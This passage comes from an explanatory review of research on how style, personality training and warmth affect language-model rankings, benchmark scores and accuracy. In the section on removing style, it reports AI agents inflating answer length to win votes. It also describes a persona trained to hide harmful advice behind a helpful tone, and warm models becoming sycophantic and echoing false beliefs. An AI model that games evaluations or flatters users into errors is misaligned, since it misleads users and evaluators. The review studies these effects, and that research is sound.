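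Tone looks much more important without any adjustment. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because they don't account for length or for the possibility that the better models also write more cheerfully. Surprisingly, very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users asked for rudeness, with prompts such as "Roast me".

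The near-zero coefficient for emoji seems to conflict with *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which reports that both people and AI judges favour responses with lists, links, bold text and emoji. One possible explanation is that emoji mostly appear in enthusiastic responses, and Chen and colleagues' formula has a separate coefficient for enthusiasm.

The Huang columns show that the coefficients don't carry over from one set of voters and models to another. Bold text seemed to matter in the first round but not at all in the second. The estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, so some of the difference is noise. In the first round, the plausible range for the length coefficient ran from −0.04 to 0.37. Longer answers also tend to have more formatting, since they have more room for lists, and the two effects are hard to separate in a small sample.

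### Finding the differences automatically

Style control only covers features that someone has thought to count. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used language models to find how two models differ. It calls each difference a "vibe" and describes it as a scale between two extremes, such as formal and friendly.

To start the search, GPT-4o reads a few prompts at a time, along with both models' responses, and lists the differences it finds. It then condenses the lists into the most common differences. Two cheaper AI judges score every pair of responses on each difference, giving 1 if model A shows more of the trait, −1 if model B does, and 0 if they show it equally. Each judge sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.

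Dunlap and colleagues then drop any difference that the judges hardly agree on, which they define as a Cohen's kappa below 0.2. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.) They also drop a difference if its average score is within 0.05 of zero, because it doesn't separate the two models. Next, GPT-4o looks at pairs where the remaining differences fail to identify which model wrote which response, and suggests new differences. After three rounds, the researchers keep the ten most useful differences and test them on new pairs. One formula uses the ten scores to predict which model wrote each response, and another predicts which response the voter preferred.

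In Arena votes between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the method found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting, and commented less on ethics. Voters tended to favour these traits, except for humour on some subjects. The ten differences the method found identified the model with 80 percent accuracy but predicted the vote with only 61 percent accuracy. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time on both tasks.

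A trait can make a model easy to recognise without affecting how much people like it. If two models win equally often, knowing which one wrote each response doesn't help predict the votes. Llama 3 70B ranked close to its two rivals, so recognising its responses could have helped only a little in predicting which response would win. The 11 points above chance must come largely from differences between individual responses, such as Llama being funnier than usual on one prompt and plainer on another.

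Even a perfect program couldn't predict every vote, because voters disagree with each other and a single vote is partly luck. If 70 of every 100 voters would choose the same response in a typical pair, the program would predict only 70 percent of single votes, and 61 percent would be about halfway between chance and that limit. Dunlap and colleagues didn't measure the limit. The remaining gap is presumably due partly to whether the response was correct or answered the question, which the ten differences mostly don't cover.

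Traits that distinguished the models better did not predict votes better. For comparison, the researchers used ten general traits, such as humour, conciseness and logical rigour, that GPT-4o had listed without seeing the responses. These were less accurate at identifying which model wrote a response (72 percent) but predicted the same share of votes (61 percent).

People want different things from a response depending on the task. Responses with humour and emotional language tended to win in writing and general chat but lose in science, mathematics and programming, where logical rigour mattered most. A formula with a single coefficient for humour averages these opposite effects, so the coefficient may be close to zero even though humour matters in both cases. Arena's small coefficients for tone could hide similar differences between tasks.

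Accuracy figures like these also need to be compared with a baseline. In a test on mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had solved correctly, the differences identified the model 97 percent of the time and predicted the preferred response 73 percent of the time. Although 73 percent is well above 61 percent, always guessing GPT-4o would have done slightly better, because the AI judges that supplied the preferences in this test chose GPT-4o in 76 percent of cases.

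VibeCheck is better at detecting differences in style than factual errors. In earlier research, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck detected most of the differences they reported, including that ChatGPT's answers were longer and more formal, but missed ChatGPT's tendency to invent facts. VibeCheck's results also vary somewhat from run to run.

### Working code and obeyed instructions

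Programming is a useful case because a computer can check qualities of an answer besides correctness. Most coding benchmarks run a program on test inputs and check whether the output is right. A user may also want short lines, or comments that explain each step. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding such requests to a benchmark would bring it closer to human preference in *SWE-IF* (first released as *Vibe Checker*).

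They wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as keeping every line under 79 characters or giving each function no more than a certain number of branches. They attached these to 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, and ran 31 models. Each model received one score for working code and another for obeying an added instruction. The researchers then blended the two:

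blend = α × instructions + (1 − α) × working code

They varied α from 0 to 1 and correlated each blend with the models' Arena coding scores, which come from more than 800,000 votes.

A combination of the scores for following instructions and for working code always matched the human votes best. On the practical tasks, the ordinary correlation was highest with 40 percent of the weight on instructions (α = 0.4), and the rank correlation was highest with 70 percent. Alone, the instruction score predicted the votes better on practical tasks, while the working-code score did so on contest problems. Four of the models illustrate the combined score on the practical tasks, with α at 0.4.

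| Model | Working code | Instruction obeyed | Blend | Arena coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 51% | 89% | 66 | 1481 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 83% | 61 | 1467 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 49% | 71% | 58 | 1325 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 68% | 57 | 1431 |

Qwen 2.5 Coder produced working code slightly more often than GPT-5, but voters strongly preferred GPT-5, which followed instructions better. DeepSeek V3 is an exception, since voters rated it far above Qwen 2.5 Coder despite its slightly lower blended score.

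The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Zhong and colleagues chose α after seeing the votes, and a blend chosen this way can't do worse than either of its parts alone. However, the improvement was clear on both sets of tasks and remained when they used Arena scores without style control. The second weakness is harder to fix. Arena's voters wrote their own prompts, and most hadn't given instructions such as keeping lines under 79 characters. Models that follow such instructions may be better at understanding requests in general, and voters may have rewarded that instead.

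Adding five instructions also lowered the models' scores for working code on the practical tasks, by an average of about 6 percent of their original value. Even Claude 4 Opus, the best at following instructions, satisfied all five on only 47 percent of tasks when it received them together. A benchmark that only tests whether the code works can't detect when a model ignores instructions to keep it working.

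### Whether a ranking should remove style

The argument for removing style is that it's easy to change without improving the answer. Zhang and colleagues report that people and AI judges prefer longer responses even when their quality is equal or lower. They add that models can learn to exploit such preferences during training, because formatting is usually easier to improve than content.

Some agents in the Huang study did much the same. In the first round, the longer answer had won 72 percent of the votes that had a winner. One agent studied the votes on its model, concluded that length was "the only lever", and changed its training examples and instructions to produce longer answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained the model that gained most in the second round. That model's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its gap behind NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35, while its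 benchmark progress rose by only 4 points.

But the same example also supports the opposite view. A 61-token answer is about three sentences, and someone who asks for an analysis or a travel plan has good reason to want more. The 207 and 35 are scores after style control, so the model improved by far more than the formula attributes to length. It may have become more complete and useful in ways the benchmarks didn't measure. Models can also make such gains without writing longer answers. Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and the typical answer from the model that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained fell from 519 tokens to 305 without a drop in score.

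Li and colleagues accept that their method can't settle the matter, because length and quality may have a common cause. For example, a worked solution to a puzzle is longer than a bare answer and also more helpful. The coefficient for length combines the value of useful explanation with the appeal of padding, and style control removes both. It may therefore underrate a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful content. It can also overrate a model whose answers cover weak content with a confident tone or flattery, because the four standard features don't include either.

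Researchers could separate the two effects by showing voters randomly assigned versions of the same answer that differ only in layout or in the amount of repetition. Li and colleagues say they want to run such trials. Until someone does, the coefficients can show what tends to win but not why.

Which ranking to use depends on the decision. In the second round of the Huang study, the Astra-trained model and NVIDIA's version were almost level with style control, at 1,061 and 1,054 points, but NVIDIA's version was clearly ahead without it. In an extra set of 65 votes between the two, NVIDIA's version won 39 and lost 18, and the other eight had no winner. That preference of about two to one matters to someone choosing a chatbot for the public. The style-controlled scores are more useful for choosing a model to build on, because a developer can change its layout and length with a sentence of instructions.

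Controlling for style can change which model ranks first. Among the models whose Arena coding scores Zhong and colleagues list, Claude 4 Opus ranked fifth without style control in September 2025 and first with it. Arena publishes both rankings, so readers can at least see when the result depends on style. Some formatting should probably count in both rankings. A numbered list, for example, makes a recipe easier to follow, so a voter who prefers it is judging the answer's usefulness correctly.

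*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) aims to build benchmarks that rank models in the same order as human voters do. If voters favor padded answers, a benchmark built to match their votes may favor them too, and it will no longer provide an independent check on the votes.

### Private testing on Arena

Developers can also benefit from voters' tastes by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that wins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting a few companies do this in private and publish only their best result. It found that one company had tested 27 private versions before a release. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the paper that identifies the company as Meta and the release as Llama 4. He also notes that the paper acknowledges some of its own authors had submitted models to Arena.

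Picking the highest of several scores biases the result upward even if all the versions are identical, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several versions to the real website and report that this produced higher scores, even for identical models.

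Arena replied that the 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes arrived after release. It also objected that the paper had left out margins of error. Two identical models had scored 1069 and 1054, but each score was uncertain by about 20 points or more. Arena denied favouring large companies, saying that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the website had room for. It had helped Cohere, a smaller company, test nine versions in the first months of 2025.

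A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate of the gain from luck. If each version gets 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, chance typically moves its score by about 6 points. The best of 50 identical versions would then score about 14 points too high on average, close to Arena's figure of 11. For the best of ten versions to gain 100 points, their scores would have to vary by about 65 points. Chance alone would produce that much variation only if each version had around 30 votes.

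A gain of 100 points is still possible if the versions really differ. Arena regards that as a benefit because testing then helps a company find its best model. But "best" means the version that Arena's voters prefer, and a company could produce 27 versions with the same knowledge whose answers differ only in length, formatting and cheerfulness. The experimental Llama 4's fall in Chen and colleagues' adjusted ranking is consistent with this kind of selection, though it doesn't prove that Meta chose that version for its style.

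Arena promised to state that every developer may test several versions. It also said that if a company tests more than ten at once, Arena will mark the chosen model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes after release. New votes will correct for luck but not for a style that voters like, because the new voters will probably like it too.

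## What character training changes in benchmark scores and in responses

Character training is post-training meant to change a model's manner or personality. Researchers can use it to test how a trait affects benchmark scores and responses, by training copies of one model towards different traits and comparing the results. Comparing models from different companies can't isolate a trait's effect on benchmark scores, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else. AI companies already use character training on their products, but they don't publish full details of their methods.

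### Training a persona in three stages

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small models (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B) to take on 11 personas. Most were about manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three were more about values: a candid "flourishing" persona that puts the good of humanity first, a gentle "loving" one, and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice behind a helpful tone.

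In the first stage, the researchers write a "constitution", a list of about ten statements in which the assistant describes its own character. In the second, a larger model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 Air, uses the constitution to answer a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then train the small model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the in-character answers more probable and the model's usual answers less probable.

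In the third stage, the small model trains on 10,000 texts it has written about itself, such as an encyclopaedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations it has held with a copy of itself. This makes the persona harder to dislodge. To test this, Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question and then asked the trained model to say more. A program tried to identify the persona from the trained model's answer. For Llama, the program scored 0.79 after two stages and 0.95 after all three, where 1 is perfect.

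A new persona can change the style of an answer without changing its substance. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama gave a one-sentence refusal. The sarcastic version made a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic version described rivers carving stone, but neither response included a place to buy steroids.

### Inferring a trait from a silent choice

Maiya and colleagues measured the change in character with a method they call revealed preferences. They gave the model two single-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's prompt, and an AI judge decided from the answer which trait it had chosen. The researchers drew the pairs at random from about 150 traits and collected 25,000 judgments for each test.

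They converted the verdicts into Elo scores, which work much like the Bradley–Terry scores for models but compare traits instead. An average trait scores about 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, a trait 200 points ahead of another should win about 76 percent of the time.

Training strengthened the traits in each constitution and weakened their opposites, even though the constitutions described only the desired behaviour. The flourishing and loving versions of Llama both became less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing version put more weight on ethics, while the loving one was gentler and more contemplative. Training also made different models more alike. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 once all three had the loving persona.

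This test does not rely on a model's description of itself, but the model is still shown the trait names and may favour whichever sounds better. Comparing scores before and after training removes some of that bias, because the original model was shown the same names. GLM-4.5 Air also both wrote the in-character training answers and judged the results, so it may only have been detecting its own version of a loving assistant. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend adding human raters.

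### Benchmark scores before and after training

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on the three personas concerned with values. Besides MMLU, they used TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and ARC-Challenge (harder school science questions). The table shows the change in each score from the original model's, in percentage points.

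| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama, misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
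| Gemma, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemma, misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, fell by about 7 points with both benign personas. Each of those scores has a standard error of only 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop occurred even with the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell hard truths. The researchers conclude that only the misaligned persona lost notable capability. That is broadly right for MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but it overlooks the drop on TruthfulQA.

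Qwen's WinoGrande score rose by 8 to 11 points with all three personas, including the misaligned one. Most of this rise probably came from something the three training runs had in common rather than from the persona. Training a fourth copy the same way with a bland constitution would show how much of each change comes from the procedure.

The misaligned persona may score lower because the model learned to favor wrong answers, rather than because it lost knowledge. The persona's constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, so its training examples included many subtly wrong answers. This explanation would fit Qwen, which lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than 1 on MMLU. Llama lost heavily on both, and the scores alone can't show whether training removed its knowledge or taught it to avoid correct answers.

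The tests also scored the models without having them write anything. For each question, a program compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This is a reasonable way to test knowledge, but it can't detect a persona that rambles, jokes at the wrong moment or makes the answer hard to find.

### Same accuracy, different decisions

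*More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Your LLM, Your Style*, looked for effects on judgement as well as manner. The researchers used the "Thinking" and "Feeling" preferences from the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality questionnaire. Thinking emphasises logic and consistency, and Feeling emphasises personal values and other people. They used DPO on 12,159 pairs of contrasting responses to train two copies of each of four models, two from Meta and two from Alibaba. One copy was trained to prefer the Thinking response and the other to prefer the Feeling response.

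They then tested the copies on three levels of situational task:

- **Interpretation:** the model decides what something means, such as whether an indirect reply to a question amounts to yes or no.
- **Individual decisions:** the model chooses between options such as lotteries, travel routes or slot machines.
- **Interactive decisions:** the model responds to someone else, for example by accepting a film recommendation or asking to hear more first.

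The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on one task from each level, on a Myers–Briggs questionnaire, and on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions. The last two columns are for the original model when given a short instruction to use a Thinking or Feeling preference. All figures are percentages.

| Measurement | Original | Trained, Thinking | Trained, Feeling | Prompted, Thinking | Prompted, Feeling |
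|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: "Feeling" answers | 63 | 39 | 83 | 9 | 94 |
| Calls an indirect reply unclear | 24 | 3 | 72 | 3 | 6 |
| Picks the slot machine with fewer past results | 74 | 84 | 31 | 79 | 63 |
| Asks for more information about a film | 21 | 6 | 75 | 10 | 6 |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 82 | 82 | 82 | 79 | 77 |

The trained copies had almost the same science scores but made very different decisions. The Feeling copy gave definite judgments much less often, whether about the meaning of a reply, a little-tested machine or a film. This affected accuracy on tasks with a reference answer, and which trait did better depended on the task. The Thinking copy matched the human labels on 71 percent of indirect replies, the original on 59 percent and the Feeling copy on only 24 percent. The Feeling copy was the most accurate of the three at judging how committed a speaker is to a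 claim.

Prompting produced more extreme questionnaire scores than training but didn't reproduce the trained behaviour, so the questionnaire alone would have made prompting look more effective. With the Feeling prompt, the original model gave Feeling answers to 94 percent of the questionnaire, more than the Feeling copy did. But the prompted model asked about films less often than it had without a prompt, while the Feeling copy asked far more often. The prompt also told the model to follow the output format exactly, which may have discouraged hesitation.

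The effects varied in size between models. The Feeling copy of Llama 3.1 8B called 68 percent of indirect replies unclear, up from 28 percent for the original. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure rose only from 64 to 67 percent. The smaller Qwen model barely changed on indirect replies, but its Feeling copy walked away from 48 percent of simulated negotiations, compared with 7 percent for the original and 0.3 percent for the Thinking copy. The other three models almost never walked away, whichever copy was negotiating.

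Liu and colleagues also gave each trained copy the opposite instruction, such as a Thinking prompt for a Feeling copy. In 73.9 percent of 138 comparisons, they classed the effect of training as "retained", meaning that the copy's result had not crossed to the other side of the original model's. This figure is somewhat too high because it includes more than 20 cases in which training had made no difference. Without them, the share is a little over two-thirds. The rule can also miss a real effect, since it compares a prompted copy with an unprompted original, and it is fairer to give both the same prompt. With a Thinking prompt, the original Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine 79 percent of the time and the Feeling copy 66 percent, so some effect of the training remained.

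### How stable the capability scores were

Across two trained copies of each of the four models and three benchmarks, 22 of the 24 changes in capability scores were smaller than 1.2 percentage points. The largest was a fall of 2.25 points for the Thinking copy of Llama 3.2 3B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. By contrast, prompting for a personality lowered ARC-Easy accuracy by 0.85 to 5.65 points in all six conditions (three models with two prompts each).

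The mathematics results offer limited reassurance because scores fell sharply under a stricter scoring rule. On GSM8K, the Thinking and Feeling copies of Llama 3.2 3B scored 78.5 and 78.4 percent, close to the original's 79.2, when an answer counted as correct if any number in the response matched the right one. In a later comparison, Liu and colleagues accepted only the last number, and the two copies scored 35 and 13 percent.

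The stricter rule probably penalises a response that reaches the right answer and then mentions another number, and the lenient rule gives credit for a correct number that appears by accident in a wrong solution, so neither measures mathematical ability cleanly. But the 22-point gap between the copies suggests that the training changed how they laid out or finished their answers, which the scores under the lenient rule didn't show. Liu and colleagues don't give the original model's score under the strict rule, so it isn't clear how far either copy moved from it.

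### Much stronger personality prompts

The Thinking and Feeling prompts were only two sentences long and fairly mild. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used much stronger ones. To make a model low in conscientiousness, for example, they told it to answer as someone described by ten adjectives, starting with "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy". They tested high, medium and low levels of each Big Five trait on five models, without any training.

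The table shows the percentage of questions that two of the models answered correctly on MMLU and on a test of everyday moral judgement from the ETHICS benchmark.

| Personality in the prompt | GPT-4.1, MMLU | GPT-4.1, moral judgement | DeepSeek-V3, MMLU | DeepSeek-V3, moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 71.4 | 89.4 | 71.5 |
| Low conscientiousness | 67.8 | 38.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
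| Low agreeableness | 83.8 | 41.3 | 87.6 | 39.5 |
| Both of these, with high neuroticism | 84.1 | 45.0 | 87.8 | 62.8 |

Low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4.1's MMLU score by almost 17 points, far more than any effect of the milder prompts. It also made the model change its answer 99 percent of the time when a user challenged it, up from 10 percent. DeepSeek-V3's MMLU score fell by only about 1 point. Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at acting out a personality, but that doesn't explain the difference between these two models, because DeepSeek-V3 started with the higher score.

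GPT-4.1 presumably didn't lose any knowledge, since a prompt doesn't change the model. An instruction to be extremely careless is close to an instruction to get things wrong, and GPT-4.1 may have followed it. The last row of the table supports this reading. The prompt in that row contained all the same adjectives for low conscientiousness, plus others for low agreeableness and high neuroticism, yet GPT-4.1 scored almost as well on MMLU as it did with no personality prompt. If low conscientiousness reliably reduced the model's accuracy, adding two more traits shouldn't have restored it.

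Low agreeableness had a more consistent effect. It lowered moral judgement scores by 20 to 32 points in all five models, while MMLU scores fell by less than 5 points in every model except the smallest, Llama 3 8B. Because a trait can affect some benchmarks much more than others, a report that standard benchmark scores stayed the same means little unless the researchers name the benchmarks.

### Strength, coherence and accuracy

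Personality prompts and training both come in degrees. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, increased one trait, playfulness, in steps and measured benchmark performance at each step. Their method starts from a standard result about post-training. If *r* is the reward for a response and β limits how far the model can move from its starting point, the ideal outcome is

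new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

To amplify a trait, the researchers add a second term to the reward:

r′ = r + λs

Here *s* measures how strongly a response expresses the trait, and λ sets how much *s* counts. The value of *s* is calculated from the model's internal activity, using the average difference between its activity for playful and neutral responses.

An invented example shows why accuracy can suffer. Suppose that, before training, a model is equally likely to give a plain, correct answer with a reward of 2 or a playful, muddled one with a reward of 1. Let *s* be 0 for the plain answer and 1 for the playful one, and let β be 1. With λ at 0, training makes the correct answer 2.7 times as likely as the muddled one. With λ at 1, the two are equally likely. With λ at 2, the muddled answer is 2.7 times as likely. The reward never favours mistakes as such, but a large enough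 λ makes playfulness count for more than correctness.

In the experiment, an AI judge's ratings of playfulness rose with every increase in λ, while the average score on a suite of benchmarks fell roughly linearly. The model could become fairly playful with a slight loss of performance. So a claim that a trait has no effect on capability may hold only for a mild version of the trait, and a study that tests a single strength can't show where the losses begin.

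When Bhalla and colleagues used the same method to reduce sycophancy, the trait hardly changed, even at weights high enough to lower benchmark scores. They suspect that the training data contained too few clear examples of sycophancy. They also found that training a model to use less of one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced other kinds too, such as tables and emoji. An experiment meant to change one trait may therefore change several.

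Coherence needs to be measured separately from trait expression, because a judge looking only for a trait could easily give full marks to both a sensible response and a useless one. Maiya and colleagues compared character training with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. They asked sarcastic versions of Llama whether vaccines were mostly a way for doctors to make money. The steered model produced capital letters and long hyphenated phrases that barely made sense. The trained model mocked the user's internet research and then pointed out that doctors are generally paid whether or not people get vaccinated.

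Maiya and colleagues therefore had GLM-4.5 Air compare pairs of answers for coherence as well, and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order. The judge rated the trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78 percent of cases for Llama, 94 percent for Qwen and 82 percent for Gemma. Trained models also beat prompted ones by a wide margin for Llama and Qwen, but the result for Gemma was close to even, at 57 percent. The judge's role in creating the training data could have biased these results too. Still, the vaccine answers show that coherence and strength can vary separately, which a multiple-choice benchmark would not reveal.

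### Nine frontier models on 144 traits

The revealed-preference test also works on commercial models whose training is secret. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) applied it to nine models from different companies, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. The study used 144 traits and 10,256 choices per model, again with GLM-4.5 Air as the judge.

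The models ranked the traits similarly. Across the 36 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.76, and the lowest was 0.64. "Structured" came first for six of the nine models and no lower than ninth for the others. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" were in the bottom 15 for every model. The models differed most on traits in the middle of the ranking, many of them stylistic, such as "poetic", "contemplative" and "playful".

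Krishna and colleagues measured this pattern with the standard deviation of each trait's rank across the models. It averaged 9 places for the most expressed traits, 16 for the least expressed and 22.5 for those in the middle. The method itself produces part of this pattern, because a trait can have an average rank near the top only if almost every model places it there, but it can have a middling average even if some models rank it very high and others very low. The correlations between pairs of models are better evidence of agreement because they don't have this problem.

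Every model preferred traits typical of an assistant, such as "precise", to creative ones, such as "imaginative". The preference was weakest in the models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral, and strongest in GPT-5.1, whose creative traits had an average Elo score of 757. On the usual Elo scale, a trait with that score would beat an average one about 20 percent of the time.

A low rank for "sycophantic" means that the models seldom acted on that word when the prompt offered an alternative, and almost any alternative sounds better. A model could avoid the label and still agree too readily with a user who is wrong.

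### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, users complained that the new model's personality was colder and more mechanical. Krishna and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, a later version, to see whether their test would detect such a change.

The two models' trait rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.83, but some traits changed rank considerably. "Poetic" fell from 29th to 124th, the largest drop of any trait, and "enthusiastic" fell by 47 places. "Patient" rose from 79th to 17th and "structured" from 9th to 1st. The researchers believe the two models probably share the same pre-training, in which case the differences come mostly from later stages. They also cite OpenAI's tests, in which the share of sycophantic responses fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent.

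A model that is less poetic and enthusiastic and more structured could well seem colder, so the results fit the complaints, but only loosely. The complaints were about GPT-5 and came from people who felt strongly enough to post them, while the test used GPT-5.1 and single responses instead of long conversations. The rise in "patient" also doesn't fit the complaints, since patience usually helps make someone seem warm.

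A language model judged the responses in this comparison, which Krishna and colleagues name as a limitation. No human rater read them, so the study can't show whether people would notice the changes in rank or whether a loss of poetry is what users meant by coldness. A direct test would have people rate the warmth of unlabelled responses from both models to the same prompts.

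## Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to be warmer can make its answers less accurate, even when its standard benchmark scores stay the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to be warmer and compared their error rates with those of the originals. They define warmth by users' perception, as the degree to which a model's responses lead users to infer good intentions, but they measure the loss of accuracy with an answer key.

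The researchers expected warmer models to be less accurate because people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, tell white lies or avoid contradicting others. A model that learns from human writing might pick up these habits along with the friendly wording.

### Rewriting the training conversations

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations into six types, such as factual questions, advice and refusals, and drew equally from each. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 model responses.

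GPT-4o then rewrote every response as if the user's "closest and most supportive friend" had written it. Its instructions were to show empathy, reassure the user, validate their feelings, and use informal language and the word "we", while keeping all the facts and adding very little.

The researchers trained five models to imitate the rewritten responses: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared the original version of each model with the version trained for two passes.

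### Scoring warmth from text

To track warmth during training, they used SocioT Warmth, a metric that Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, built from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 can estimate how probable a piece of text is after a given opening. The metric compares two sets of openings:

warmth = log [ P(text after a warm opening) / P(text after a cold opening) ]

The warm openings are "The friend said" and versions that replace "friend" with "lover", "mentor" or "idol". The cold ones use "stranger", "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator". A text that is equally likely after both sets scores 0, and one that is 1.2 times as likely after the warm openings as after the cold ones scores 0.18. Texts with personal pronouns and positive words tend to score high, while texts with long words and analytical language tend to score low.

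Four students labelled 120 texts as warm or cold to check the metric. They agreed with each other moderately well, and the texts they called warm scored higher on average. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) later had people rate responses for empathy, then tested whether the metric could pick the more empathetic of two responses to the same question. It matched people's ratings in only 31 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for GPT-4o and 80 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

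Guessing would do better than 31 percent unless many pairs were tied. The test was hard because some pairs differed only subtly, and empathy isn't quite the same as warmth. But the metric rose for all three models that Shi and colleagues trained to be warm, so it may be adequate for showing that a model has become warmer across many responses, though it is a poor way to choose between two responses. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't rely on it alone, since human raters also found the retrained models' responses warmer than the originals'.

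People don't necessarily prefer warmer text. Cheng and colleagues found that, across several large datasets of human preferences, the responses people chose scored slightly lower on warmth than the ones they rejected.

### Errors on four tests

Ibrahim and colleagues chose four tests with verifiable answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA, MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other false claims). They used 500 questions from each of the first three and all 125 from Disinfo. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

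Training models to be warmer raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The simple average is 6.8 points, but the paper's main figure, 7.43, comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between tests and models. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent, and the average increase was about 60 percent of the starting rate.

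Some of the errors don't look like gaps in knowledge. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the warm GPT-4o was asked which war without American involvement had the most casualties. It named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it. The warm Mistral Small was asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina. It replied that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified documents.

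GPT-4o, which marked the answers, agreed with two of the researchers on 90 and 86 percent of a sample, while the researchers agreed with each other on 96 percent. Random marking mistakes would tend to hide a difference between the warm and original models, and mistakes could create one only if GPT-4o wrongly failed the warm models' answers more often.

The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or reasons for asking. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points.

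When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. The warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief, so most of that gap isn't extra agreement with the user. In the earlier version's regression, the gap was 7.6 points without a wrong belief and 11.0 with one, so the belief accounts for about 3.4 points.

### Why the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points

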